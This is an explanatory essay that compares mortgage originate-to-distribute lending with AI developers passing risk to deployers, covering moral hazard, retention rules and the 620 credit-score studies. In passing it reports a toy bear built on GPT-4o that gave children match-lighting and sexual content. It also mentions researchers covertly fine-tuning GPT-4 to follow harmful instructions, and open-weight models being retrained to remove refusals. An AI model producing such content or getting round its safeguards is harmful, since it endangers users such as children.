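# Does passing risk to deployers weaken AI developers' safety testing? The comparison with mortgage lending

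## The comparison between mortgage lenders and AI model developers

Originate-to-distribute lending is the practice of making loans to sell them rather than hold them to maturity. It became common in the American mortgage market in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and many people blamed it for the crisis. Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, summarizes the usual account, in which lenders grew lax about screening, the costly checking of a borrower before a loan, because a lender who sells a mortgage soon after making it no longer loses money if the borrower defaults. Furfine also cites the economist Paul Willen, who argues nearly the opposite, that financial firms made the crisis worse partly by keeping too much exposure to real estate.

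AI developers, the organisations that train general-purpose AI models, also pass their product on, as many models reach the public inside products that other firms build. These firms are deployers, a term for anyone who builds on a model someone else trained or puts one into use. They deal with the customers and carry much of the risk when something goes wrong. For a developer, screening means testing a model for dangers and faults before release. The comparison with mortgage lending suggests that developers may test less when deployers carry the risk. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party takes less care because someone else bears the loss and cannot see how much care it took.

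### One loan and one model

*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) follows a pool of 3,949 mortgages from the lender to the final investors. New Century Financial, then the second-largest American lender to people with poor credit histories (subprime borrowers), made the loans in the second quarter of 2006. They totaled $881 million, an average of $223,221 each.

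For a typical loan in that pool, a household applies to New Century, more likely to refinance a house it already owns than to buy one. New Century checks the application, lends the money and collects fees. The loan probably has a low "teaser" interest rate for two or three years and a higher, floating rate after that, as 88% of the pool did by value. On a plain $225,000 loan of this type, the monthly payment rises by 14% in month 25 and by another 12% in month 31, even if market rates don't change. Much of the evidence on whether New Century lent wisely therefore arrives two years after the loan is signed.

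By then New Century had long since sold the loan. The buyer was a subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which acted as sponsor, meaning it bought loans, pooled them and arranged the sale of securities. Goldman passed the loans to a trust that existed only to own them. The trust paid for them by issuing securities that gave investors claims on the loan payments. This process is called securitization. The rating agencies Moody's and S&P graded the securities, and Ocwen collected the borrowers' payments for a fee of about $4.4 million a year.

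A lender in this chain earns its money when it makes and sells the loans, through fees from the borrower and a margin on the sale. Ashcraft and Schuermann give the example of $100 million in loans that sell for $102 million. Investors bear the later losses, but a lender that breaks a promise it made about a loan generally has to buy that loan back. New Century made 26 such promises, including that none of the loans was already in default. A lender can only buy loans back if it has the money, and New Century filed for bankruptcy on 2 April 2007, about a year after it made the loans. Other lenders also sold their subprime loans. Between 2001 and 2006, the value of subprime securities issued rose from 46% to 75% of the value of subprime loans made.

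A talking teddy bear named Kumma illustrates the AI chain. OpenAI, the developer, trained the language model GPT-4o. FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, was the deployer and built the model into the bear. Children were the users. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, reported that the bear gave details on how to find and ignite matches and talked in depth about sex (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*).

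Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add a recipient at the end of the chain, who experiences what an AI system does without having had any part in producing it. No report links the bear to a fire, but if it had caused one, the neighbours would have been recipients. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user. Real chains are often longer, with several deployers adapting a model in turn.

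### What the developer keeps under each form of distribution

How much control, revenue and risk a developer gives up depends on how it releases the model. In the simplest case, the developer offers the model through its own product, such as ChatGPT. It runs the model on servers it controls, sees how people use it, and can change it or switch it off. It also collects the whole subscription price. Because there is no separate deployer, an injured user complains directly to the developer. The closest equivalent in mortgage lending is a loan that the lender keeps on its own books.

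Under API access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and deployers send it requests, usually for a fee. The developer shares the revenue from the final product but keeps earning for as long as deployers use the model. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic had $16.3bn of revenue from all its business in the first half of 2026, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models. Reselling puts another company between developer and deployer.

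API access gives developers real control over deployers, but the case of the Kumma teddy bear also shows the limits of that control. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the bear's maker, within days of PIRG's report, citing a ban on any use that endangers or sexualises minors. A mortgage lender has no such power over a loan it has sold. Later the same month, however, Futurism found that customers could choose OpenAI's newest models, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, to power the bear, so the suspension seemed to be over. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* confirms that the toy returned to the market. Developers also don't necessarily check new customers closely. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, PIRG tested the sign-up process and found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic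 asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

When a developer offers a model through an API, its legal exposure depends on contracts and court decisions. A contract may include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses from specified claims. Developers still consider themselves exposed. Anthropic, for example, has told investors that it could face large and unpredictable legal claims if its AI agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

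Developers give up the most when they release an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, or weights. OpenAI does not serve its own open-weight models, the gpt-oss family, through its API or ChatGPT, so it earns no access fees when others use them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. The same document tells firms that in some contexts they will need their own safeguards to match those the API provides. The developer still risks damage to its reputation and whatever liability a court might find.

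Some developers let API customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data, so customers can modify a model even without access to its weights. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it acted on harmful instructions. Williams and colleagues still expect developers to have less oversight of what happens to an open model than to one offered through an API.

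### Three conditions for weaker screening

Selling a risk does not by itself make the seller careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proper check of a borrower costs $1,000 and saves $3,000 in expected losses. A lender that keeps the loan will do the check. So will a lender that sells it, if buyers can tell a checked loan from an unchecked one and pay $3,000 more for it. Screening suffers where three conditions hold together:

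- The loss falls on someone other than the party that does the checking.
- The care taken is hard to see for those who could react to it.
- The price does not reflect that care.

In the New Century pool, the loss passed to investors, except where the buy-back promises applied. AI developers pass only part of the loss to deployers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model in which deployers alone bear the direct cost of safety accidents, because the developer does not fully control how they use its product. Anthropic's warning to its investors casts some doubt on that assumption, though the assumption may be close to the truth for everyday accidents at small deployers.

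It was hard to see how careful a mortgage lender had been because lenders hold soft information, which they can learn about a borrower but cannot easily prove to a buyer of the loan. For example, a loan officer might notice that an applicant's job looks insecure but not record it in the file. An AI developer similarly knows which tests it cut short. Reed and colleagues think that knowledge of risks often stays inside one company because of commercial confidentiality. But they also describe ignorance in the other direction, which mortgages lack. The developer knows the model's failure modes but not how people will use it. Users, who know their own purposes, may never hear of those failure modes. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined, even though no one in the chain hid anything.

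The evidence on whether mortgage investors priced risk properly is mixed. Ashcraft and Schuermann see a problem in investors' reliance on credit ratings based on models the investors could not judge. But subprime securities paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating, so investors did charge for some extra risk, even if they did not price in how careful a particular lender was. In Tsoy's model of AI development, access fees partly reflect safety. Deployers will pay more for an AI model that causes them fewer accidents, which rewards the developer for safety even if nobody can sue it. But the developer and deployer bargain over the gain, so the developer gets only part of it and may invest too little in safety. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. If a developer gives the weights away, it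 collects no access fee, so only the model's popularity can reward care.

### Differences between the two chains

Investors in mortgage securities lose their own money if borrowers default, so they have good reason to ask questions before buying. Much of the harm from AI, however, falls on people who are not party to any contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that enables someone to make intimate images of a person without consent, where the victim bears costs that the product's price leaves out. This difference makes the problem worse and also changes its nature. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the shifting of harm onto users and communities as classic moral hazard. For harm to strangers, a better term is "externality", the economist's word for a cost that a transaction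 imposes on outsiders. Better disclosure can cure much of the moral hazard between buyer and seller. But even a deployer that knows everything about a model's faults has little reason to pay to prevent losses it will never bear, unless a court or regulator forces it to.

The possible losses also differ in size. The most that can be lost on a mortgage is roughly its unpaid balance plus the costs of foreclosure. Damages from a misused model have no such limit and could exceed what the developer owns, much as New Century ran out of money before it could keep its promises to buy back loans.

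Pooling 3,949 mortgages protects investors as long as households get into trouble for separate reasons, such as illness or a lost job. It stops working when a common cause, such as a fall in house prices, hits them all. AI deployments have a common cause of failure built in, because every deployment of a model shares its faults. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which examines how far banks' risk methods carry over to AI agents, lists diversification as one that fails for this reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that modelling these correlated failures would benefit everyone, but no single firm has enough incentive to pay for it. Shared faults make poor screening of a model more harmful. However, AI has an advantage in that good screening is less expensive, because one thorough test of a model serves all its deployments,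 while a mortgage lender has to check each borrower separately.

The problem is milder for API access because the developer can fix a fault on its servers for every deployer at once, or withdraw the model. This may also tempt developers to release first and fix later, which doesn't help people the fault has already harmed. The problem is worse for open weights because nobody can recall the copies.

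Developers also tend to use the models they sell. When a company sells API access to the model behind its own chatbot, the model's faults affect its own customers as well as its deployers. This resembles risk retention, which means keeping a share of possible losses after a sale, and which American law later required of mortgage sponsors. It should make developers more careful than a lender that sold all its loans. It is less certain that a company will be careful in order to protect its reputation and future sales. New Century also needed repeat buyers, yet its lending grew by 59% a year between 2000 and 2004.

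Finally, deployers change the product, which investors in a mortgage pool can hardly do. Williams and colleagues report research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. After an accident, developer and deployer can each blame the other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cause is even harder to trace when one system's output feeds another. This makes care harder to observe than it was in mortgage lending, and it makes the effect of passing on risk harder to study. Missed mortgage payments are recorded by date for each loan, but there is no comparable record of AI harms. Williams and colleagues looked for verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm and found them "surprisingly scarce", which they suggest may be because the causal link is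 so difficult to prove.

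## Why selling a loan can weaken the lender's screening

A lender that sells part of a loan still pays the whole cost of checking the borrower but collects only part of the saving, unless buyers can see how carefully it checked and pay more for that care. A short formula illustrates how far the lender's effort falls, but the formula and its numbers are not results from the research literature.

### The effort formula

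Suppose that a default causes a loss of L, and that the lender still bears a share s of this loss after selling the rest of the loan. By putting in effort e, the lender lowers the chance of default by e, so an effort of 0.1 lowers it by ten percentage points. Effort costs c·e²/2, which means that each further step costs more than the one before. Phoning an employer is cheap, but verifying every line of an application is not. The lender chooses e to make its expected saving minus its cost as large as possible:

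s·L·e − c·e²/2

It stops where a little more effort would cost as much as it saves. The extra cost at that point is c·e and the extra saving is s·L, so

e = sL/c

Now suppose that buyers can see a fraction v of the effort and pay what it is worth to them. They own the share 1 − s, so effort also raises the sale price, and the lender chooses

e = (s + (1 − s)v)L/c

With L = 100 and c = 200, the results are:

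| Share of loss kept (s) | Fraction of effort buyers see and pay for (v) | Effort (e) | Net gain to lender and buyers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no buyers | 0.5 | 25 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.025 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.31 | 21.4 |

A lender that keeps 5% of a loan and can't show buyers how carefully it screened puts a twentieth as much effort into screening as a lender that keeps the whole loan. If buyers can see 60% of the effort, most of the damage disappears. The lender then makes 62% of the full effort but produces 86% of the full gain, because the steps it skips cost the most relative to the losses they prevent.

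The share the lender keeps also matters less when buyers see more. With v = 0, increasing that share from 0 to 5% raises effort from 0 to 0.025. With v = 0.6, the same increase raises effort only from 0.30 to 0.31. If buyers saw everything, a lender that sold the whole loan would screen as carefully as one that kept it.

For an AI developer, s is the share of the loss the developer bears, and v is how much of its testing deployers can see and reward with higher fees. The formula leaves out harm to strangers because neither the developer nor the deployer pays for it.

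### Loans that banks sold without a guarantee

Gorton and Pennacchi (1990), in *Banks and Loan Sales*, studied the seemingly puzzling growth of loan sales by American banks. Between mid-1983 and late 1989, the outstanding business loans that these banks had sold grew from $26.7 billion to a peak of $290.9 billion, even though buyers had no claim on the bank if a borrower defaulted. Economists thought that banks existed to check borrowers and monitor them after lending, and that banks would do this properly only for loans they held. On that view, buyers should have expected banks to neglect this work on loans they sold, and should have paid less for those loans.

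In Gorton and Pennacchi's model, if the buyer of a loan can't observe the bank's monitoring, the bank stops adding to it when another dollar of monitoring raises expected repayments by one dollar divided by the share of the loan it kept. The bank they studied sold 76% of a loan on average and kept 24%. With that share, it would spend another dollar on monitoring only if this raised expected repayments by about $4.17, although any increase above one dollar would benefit the bank and the buyer together. If the buyer can observe the monitoring, the two can agree on the efficient amount. These two cases correspond to v = 0 and v = 1 in the effort formula.

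Gorton and Pennacchi studied 872 loan sales by one large bank in 1987 and 1988. They looked for three things that could explain why buyers trusted the bank: an unspoken promise to take back bad loans, a share that the bank kept without a contract requiring it, and the buyers' ability to check the bank's work. They found no sign of the promise. They found weak evidence that the bank kept a larger share of the loans for which buyers demanded a higher yield, as it would if it needed to reassure them. They also found no evidence that monitoring was hidden from buyers, but the estimates were too imprecise for this to prove much.

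The setting was also unusually favourable to buyers. The average loan in the sample ran for 28 days, and over three-quarters of loan buyers in this market were other banks, which know how to judge a bank's work. An investor who buys a claim on thousands of subprime mortgages and relies on a credit rating can see much less of the lender's work.

### Why correct average prices are not enough

Screening can fall even if buyers expect it to. In the second row of the table, buyers can work out that the lender will choose an effort of 0.025, so they pay exactly what such a loan is worth and break even. The low price hurts the lender, but screening the next loan more carefully wouldn't raise it, because buyers wouldn't see the extra effort. The lender would be better off if it could commit to an effort of 0.5, which is why sellers themselves look for ways to prove that they screen carefully.

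Pooling makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 lenders of equal size sell loans into one pool, and investors can predict the pool's losses perfectly but can't trace them to individual lenders. If one lender spends $1,000 on a check that prevents $3,000 in losses, investors pay $3,000 more for the pool. The lenders share that increase equally, so the lender that did the check receives $30. In the effort formula, v is 1/100. No lender does the check, even though investors price the pool correctly.

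Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, use the example of firms that sell information about borrowers to show how a market can fail when investors can't tell good information from bad. The price reflects average quality, so firms that spend a lot on good information lose money. When they leave the market, average quality falls further.

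Lenders' reward for careful screening can also change with the amount of savings available to invest. In a model by Bolton, Santos and Scheinkman (2017), lenders can sell good loans to informed buyers or put them in a pool with bad ones. When more savings are available, the gap between the prices from these two options shrinks, and so does the reward for making good loans. *Mortgage Origination and the Rise of Securitization* models investors who knowingly hold lower-quality loans because these cost less to make, which raises the return. *Originate-to-distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Purnanandam, 2011) found evidence that banks that sold many of their mortgages neglected screening.

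Better forecasts of a pool's losses would therefore not be enough to restore screening. Buyers need to know about the individual seller, or the seller needs to keep more of the risk.

### Keeping a share as a signal of quality

Leland and Pyle are better known for explaining how a seller can prove quality by keeping a stake. In their model, an entrepreneur seeking investors for a project knows its expected return, but the investors don't. Telling them is useless because every entrepreneur would exaggerate. But investors can see what share of the project the entrepreneur keeps.

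An owner who dislikes risk would rather spread their wealth than keep a large share of one project. The owner of a poor project could copy the owner of a good one by keeping just as much, but would then depend heavily on the poor project's returns and sell only a small part at the inflated price. In equilibrium, owners of better projects keep more, and investors pay more when the owner keeps more.

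In Leland and Pyle's worked example, the amount by which a project's market value exceeds its cost is proportional to −[ln(1 − α) + α], where α is the share the owner keeps. This expression is about 0.0013 for a 5% share, 0.19 for a 50% share and 1.4 for a 90% share, so keeping half of a project supports a premium roughly 150 times as large as keeping 5% does. Owners carry more risk than they would if they could prove quality directly, but every project worth more than its cost still goes ahead.

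In this model, quality is fixed from the start, so the share a seller keeps can reveal quality but can't improve it. In the effort formula, keeping a share makes the lender work harder. A rule that requires every seller to keep a share can therefore improve effort, but it can't help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones. Cheng (2023), in *Mandatory Retention Rules and Bank Risk*, cites an argument by Guo and Wu that such a rule may even worsen buyers' information problem, because it stops sellers from using the amount they keep as a signal.

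Signalling can still encourage effort indirectly. In *Screen More, Sell Later*, Adelino, Wei and Zhao (2025) model a lender that screens borrowers and then signals a loan's quality by waiting to sell it, which leaves the lender exposed to default in the meantime. A lender that expects to be able to prove a loan's quality later has more reason to screen carefully. Delay also has an advantage over keeping a share of the loan, because the lender might later sell the share but cannot undo the delay. In American mortgage data from 2002 to 2007, loans that took longer to process also took longer to sell, and they defaulted less often once Adelino and colleagues accounted for their visible features.

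Outside information can weaken such signals. Daley, Green and Vanasco (2020), in *Securitization, Ratings, and Credit Supply*, show that credit ratings can move a market from one where banks keep loans to signal quality to one where they keep nothing and lend too freely. The effort formula roughly shows why. A lender that keeps half of a loan, with buyers who see none of its effort, chooses an effort of 0.25. If a rating lets buyers see 30% of the effort and the lender responds by selling the whole loan, effort falls to 0.15. Keeping loans is expensive, though, so Daley and colleagues find that ratings still raise efficiency if the savings from selling loans outweigh the cost of the bad ones.

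### Reputation as a substitute for retention

Before 2008, bankers usually answered worries about loan sales by saying that a lender that sold bad loans would hurt its reputation and get lower prices for its next ones. Winton and Yerramilli (2021), in *Monitoring in Originate-to-Distribute Lending*, examine when this threat is enough to make banks monitor their borrowers. In their model, a bank repeatedly makes and sells loans. Buyers can't see whether it monitors, but they can see whether its last loan defaulted. If it did, they expect less monitoring and pay less for the next loan. Because all banks in the model are alike, buyers learn nothing about a bank's character from a default, and reputation works only as a punishment.

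A default is a poor measure of neglect because it also depends on luck, so the punishment often falls on careful banks and spares careless ones. Invented numbers for Winton and Yerramilli's model show how much this matters. Suppose that a default costs 100 and that monitoring cuts its probability from 30% to 10%, so monitoring a loan is worth 20. The bank values a dollar next period at 90 cents, and cash from a sale at 10% more than repayments it would have to wait for. If the bank keeps none of the loan, concern for its reputation will lead it to monitor only if monitoring costs less than about 4. It won't monitor at a cost of 10, even though the benefit would be twice that.

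Even when monitoring costs only 2, concern for its reputation doesn't always lead the bank to monitor. The bank always monitors the next loan after one is repaid, but only about half the time after a default. Buyers know this, so they pay less for a loan that follows a default, and that lower price is the bank's penalty for the default. A single repaid loan then restores the bank's reputation.

Lending booms weaken this discipline. If demand for loans triples for one period, a bank that monitors none of its loans saves 6 instead of 2. The future profit it puts at risk is still worth only 2 today, because lending will probably return to normal. A bank that meets the extra demand therefore stops monitoring. Buyers expect this, so they pay any bank that expands only what an unmonitored loan is worth. A bank with a good reputation loses more per loan by expanding than a bank whose last loan defaulted,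 because buyers were paying it a higher price. Banks with little reputation are therefore the first to expand and stop monitoring. If the boom is large enough, banks with good reputations do the same.

This resembles what happened before 2008, but Winton and Yerramilli don't think it is the full explanation. Buyers in their model expect the neglect, whereas many real investors seem to have been more trusting.

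The boom result also depends on today's sales being large compared with future sales. A seller that expects demand to keep growing has more to lose from a damaged reputation, so the result may not carry over to AI developers if their growth lasts. A more serious problem is that reputation restrains sellers only when buyers can use a public record to trace failures to a particular seller, and no such record exists for AI harms.

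Keeping part of a loan can make up for a weak reputation. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, a bank monitors the borrower if the future profit at stake and the loss on its retained share add up to at least the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs 2 and is worth 20, keeping 10% of the loan is enough without any reputation. If concern for future profits already provides an incentive of 1.5, the bank needs to keep only 2.5%. In the model's best outcome, banks with good reputations keep little or nothing and banks with recent defaults keep more. Both keep more during booms. Winton and Yerramilli cite research that fits the prediction about defaults. In syndicated loans, which several banks make together, lead banks tended to keep a larger share in the year after they suffered large defaults.

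This outcome isn't always possible. If loans are very risky, or a bank has little need for the cash from a sale, a bank with a poor reputation may keep no share and do no monitoring. Buyers must also trust that the bank won't quietly sell its remaining share, as banks often did with the riskiest parts of securitizations. A legal requirement to keep that share could make the bank's promise believable. But Winton and Yerramilli doubt that a flat rule such as the American 5% requirement suits every case, because the right share varies with the bank, the loan and the state of the economy.

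### Proportional and first-loss slices

A seller can keep 5% of a $100m pool of loans in several ways. With a proportional slice, also called a vertical slice, it bears 5% of every loss. With a first-loss slice, also called a horizontal slice, it bears all of the first $5m of losses and nothing after that. A mezzanine slice comes next and might cover losses between $5m and $10m. The table uses invented losses to show how much the seller would save by screening carefully.

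| | Pool's losses without and with careful screening | Seller's saving: proportional slice | Seller's saving: first-loss slice | Seller's saving: mezzanine slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | $4m and $2m | $0.1m | $2m | $0 |
| Severe downturn | $12m and $8m | $0.2m | $0 | $2m |

In ordinary times, the first-loss slice rewards care twenty times as strongly as the proportional one. In the downturn it gives no reward, because losses of $8m and losses of $12m both wipe it out. *Incentives and Tranche Retention in Securitisation* (Fender and Mitchell, 2009) analyses this problem in a model where the lender chooses its screening effort before it makes the loans. It finds that a proportional or mezzanine slice can work better than a first-loss slice if a downturn is likely and would probably use up the first-loss slice. It also warns that a lender free to choose the size and form of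 its stake may choose one that leads to little screening.

With the losses in the table, the proportional slice gives the seller the stronger incentive to screen only if the seller thinks a downturn is more than 90% likely. The threshold is lower if screening saves less in ordinary times. This can happen when rising house prices hide bad loans by letting struggling borrowers refinance or sell. If screening saved only $0.2m in ordinary times, and that saving fell within the first $5m of losses, the threshold would drop to just under 50%.

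Bankruptcy creates a similar gap in incentives even for a company that sells none of its risk. A company can't lose more than it owns, so in effect it holds a first-loss slice of the harm it might have to pay for. An AI developer's owners still benefit from care that prevents a ruinous accident, but not from care that makes the accident less severe if the remaining damages would still bankrupt the company.

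Another drawback of first-loss slices, in Cheng's model, is that they make a bank more likely to gamble when it chooses loans, although they also make it more willing to monitor those loans after securitizing them. Both effects arise because a first-loss slice leaves the bank with more risk than a proportional slice of the same percentage. The bank's shareholders collect the gains when risky loans do well, but its creditors bear part of the loss if it fails, so the more risk the bank keeps, the more tempting riskier loans become.

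## What mortgage data show about loan sales and screening

Economic theory predicts that a lender will screen less carefully if it expects to sell a loan and buyers can't tell. This is hard to test because researchers usually have to infer screening from defaults. Comparing sold loans with kept loans can mislead, because lenders and investors choose which loans get sold. Comparing defaults before and after loan sales became common can also mislead, because house prices, interest rates and government policy changed in the same years.

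In an ideal experiment, researchers would randomly choose which loans a lender could sell and tell the lender before it checked the borrowers. Without such an experiment, economists have looked for rules and events that made some loans easier to sell for reasons unrelated to the borrower.

### The jump at a credit score of 620

The best-known study, *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010), relies on the FICO score, which American lenders use to rank borrowers by their risk of credit trouble in the next two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and they reflect a borrower's credit history but not income or assets. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution with borrowers who scored below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors in subprime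 loans later adopted 620 as a rule of thumb. A lender could then sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 rather than 619, although borrowers with those two scores were almost equally risky.

If the lender checks both borrowers equally well, the one with a score of 621 should be slightly less likely to default. If an easy sale makes the lender careless, that borrower may be more likely to default. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, works only if nothing else that affects defaults changes abruptly at the cutoff.

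Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of them securitized. Their main results concern low-documentation loans, for which borrowers supplied no proof of income. Lenders depend more on soft information to judge these loans, so neglecting to collect it should do more harm. About twice as many of these loans appeared just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Those just above also defaulted within two years about 10–25% more often. The average default rate was about 5%, so the gap was roughly half a percentage point to one point.

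For loans with full documentation, the cutoff was 600. The number of securitized loans doubled there too, but defaults did not differ significantly between loans just above and just below it, as one would expect if the paperwork left less for a careless lender to miss. Keys and colleagues also studied Georgia and New Jersey, which passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 that made loans harder to sell. The jumps in loan numbers and defaults at 620 shrank while the states strictly enforced these laws, and came back afterwards. Keys and colleagues took this as evidence that the cutoff mattered because of loan sales.

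### Another reason for the cutoff

Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman first challenged this interpretation in 2009. In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011), they argue that lenders used 620 in their own screening, whether or not they expected to sell the loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had contractually required lenders to follow guidelines that included the cutoff, and widely used underwriting software included it too. A lender following such a rule screens an applicant with a score of 619 more closely than one with 621, so it makes more loans above the cutoff, and more of them go bad. Some of the evidence Keys and colleagues collected fits this explanation equally well. For example, the subprime lender Advantage Mortgage stated on its website that every loan below 620 needed a second review.

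Bubb and Kaufman also object to using the number of securitized loans to measure how easily lenders could sell them. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans to borrowers with a credit score of 619 and 200 to borrowers with a score of 620, and sells 90% of each group. The number of loans sold doubles from 90 to 180, but the lender's chance of having to keep any given loan stays at 10%, so its incentive to screen is the same on both sides of the cutoff.

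Keys and colleagues mainly used data that contained only securitized loans, so they could not show whether the share of loans sold had changed. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans the lenders kept. At a credit score of 620, the number of kept loans rose by about 41% and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. Anyone who applied the original method to these loans would conclude that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

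The next table shows how the share of loans sold and the default rate changed at 620 in several samples. The first two rows are estimates by Keys and colleagues that Bubb and Kaufman quote, and the rest are Bubb and Kaufman's own. The samples follow loans for different lengths of time, so default rates can't be compared between rows.

| Loans | Share sold, just below and just above 620 | Default rate, just below and just above 620 |
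|---|---|---|
| Low-documentation loans in the private market | about 72% and 77% | about 35% and 42% |
| One subprime lender | over 90%, then 1.7 points higher | about 12%, then 10 points higher |
| Loans too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, 2003–2007 | 80.7% and 82.7% | 31.2% and 34.6% |
| All loans, July 2006 to June 2007 | 91.9% and 90.4% | 36.8% and 40.9% |
| All loans, January 2008 to June 2009 | 97.4% and 97.6% | 13.4% and 14.1% |
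| Government-insured loans, January 2008 to June 2009 | 99.9% and 100% | 13.4% and 14.3% |

In the last three rows, defaults rise at 620 even though the share sold falls or barely changes. The two rows from 2008–2009 are especially hard to reconcile with the original interpretation. Private investors had almost stopped buying new mortgages by then, with only about $2 billion of new subprime securities in 2008, so their rule of thumb is very unlikely to explain why lenders still made many more loans just above 620 than just below. The jump in loan numbers was small in the late 1990s, grew throughout the boom and was largest in 2009–2010, after the private market had collapsed.

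The sizes of the changes don't fit well either. Bubb and Kaufman find it implausible that a 1.7-point rise in the share sold could cause a 10-point rise in defaults. Under the effort formula from the previous section, if buyers see none of the lender's effort, that effort is proportional to the lender's chance of keeping the loan. If a 1.7-point change in that chance moved the default rate by 10 points, moving from selling every loan to keeping every loan would lower the rate by almost 600 points. The figures in the table's first row imply a fall of about 130 points. Both are impossible, because a default rate can't fall by more than 100 points. Real lenders need not respond in strict proportion, and a little exposure may matter more than the formula suggests, but something other than the share sold probably changed at 620.

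### The reply and what survives

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed loans from two separate markets. In the agency market, lenders sold loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which imposed strict guidelines. In the private market, they sold to investment banks and other private buyers. Keys and colleagues argued that only the private buyers of low-documentation loans used a credit score of 620 as a rule of thumb, so adding agency loans to the sample hid the change in the share sold.

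In their published reply, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) report that securitization affected how lenders screened low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time a sale took. A quicker sale leaves less time for a loan to go bad while the lender still holds it. The effect appeared in borrower characteristics that lenders did not report to investors. In *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, Keys, Piskorski and colleagues (2013) add that closer monitoring, seller guarantees or concern for reputation may have protected screening in the agency market.

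Bubb and Kaufman had already answered a draft of this reply. They found that 18% of the 2003–2007 loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy had belonged to both a government-backed buyer and a private securitizer at different times. Six months after lenders made the loans, the government-backed buyers owned 56% of those to borrowers with credit scores of 600–619. The two markets therefore overlapped, and a lender often couldn't know which type of buyer would take a loan.

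The difference in time to sale also seems too small to explain much. In the draft reply, low-documentation loans with credit scores above 620 sold 1.9 months sooner than those below. Its authors corrected the figure to 1.1 months when Bubb and Kaufman asked about it. Bubb and Kaufman's own estimate was 0.6 months.

They also argue that studying only low-documentation loans distorts the comparison, because deciding how much proof to demand is part of screening. Low-documentation loans defaulted less often than fully documented ones just below 620 (22% against 25%), but more often just above it (30% against 26%). Riskier borrowers may have skipped the paperwork when they knew lenders would accept them anyway. The state laws don't settle the dispute, because they did more than make loans harder to sell. For certain loans, Georgia required lenders to certify that the borrower had received counselling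 and to have reason to believe the borrower could pay. Either rule could reduce defaults directly.

The jump in defaults at 620 is real, and lenders probably did screen less carefully above that cutoff. But the evidence doesn't show that loan sales were the reason, and the figure of 10–25% is not a reliable estimate of their effect. Sales may still have had an effect. Bubb and Kaufman conclude only that researchers can't use the cutoff to find out and need other evidence.

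A weaker form of the argument about soft information still holds. Among loans that the government-backed companies bought, defaults rose at 620 by 4.0 points for low-documentation loans and 1.3 points for fully documented ones. Some of the gap may come from borrowers choosing between the two types, but it is consistent with careless screening doing more harm where there is less paperwork.

A comparison of AI developers could have the same problem as the 620 study. A developer might test its open-weight models less than those it offers through an API because the open-weight models are less capable and need fewer tests. The difference would then be weak evidence that passing risk to deployers reduces testing.

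### When the resale market froze

The collapse of the mortgage resale market in 2007 gave economists a different way to test how loan sales affect screening. Selling a loan sometimes took as long as two or three quarters, so lenders had to keep many loans they had made for resale. If they had screened these loans badly, the losses would appear on their own books.

Purnanandam used this event to compare American banks between the third quarter of 2006 and the first quarter of 2008. He ranked them by how many mortgages they made for resale before the freeze, relative to the mortgages they already held. Charge-offs, the bad loans that banks write off as losses, started at similar levels in the top and bottom thirds of banks. By early 2008, they had risen about fivefold in the top third and two- to threefold in the bottom third. Defaults rose more at banks that had been unable to sell the loans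 they had made for resale, which suggests that those loans were the source of the losses.

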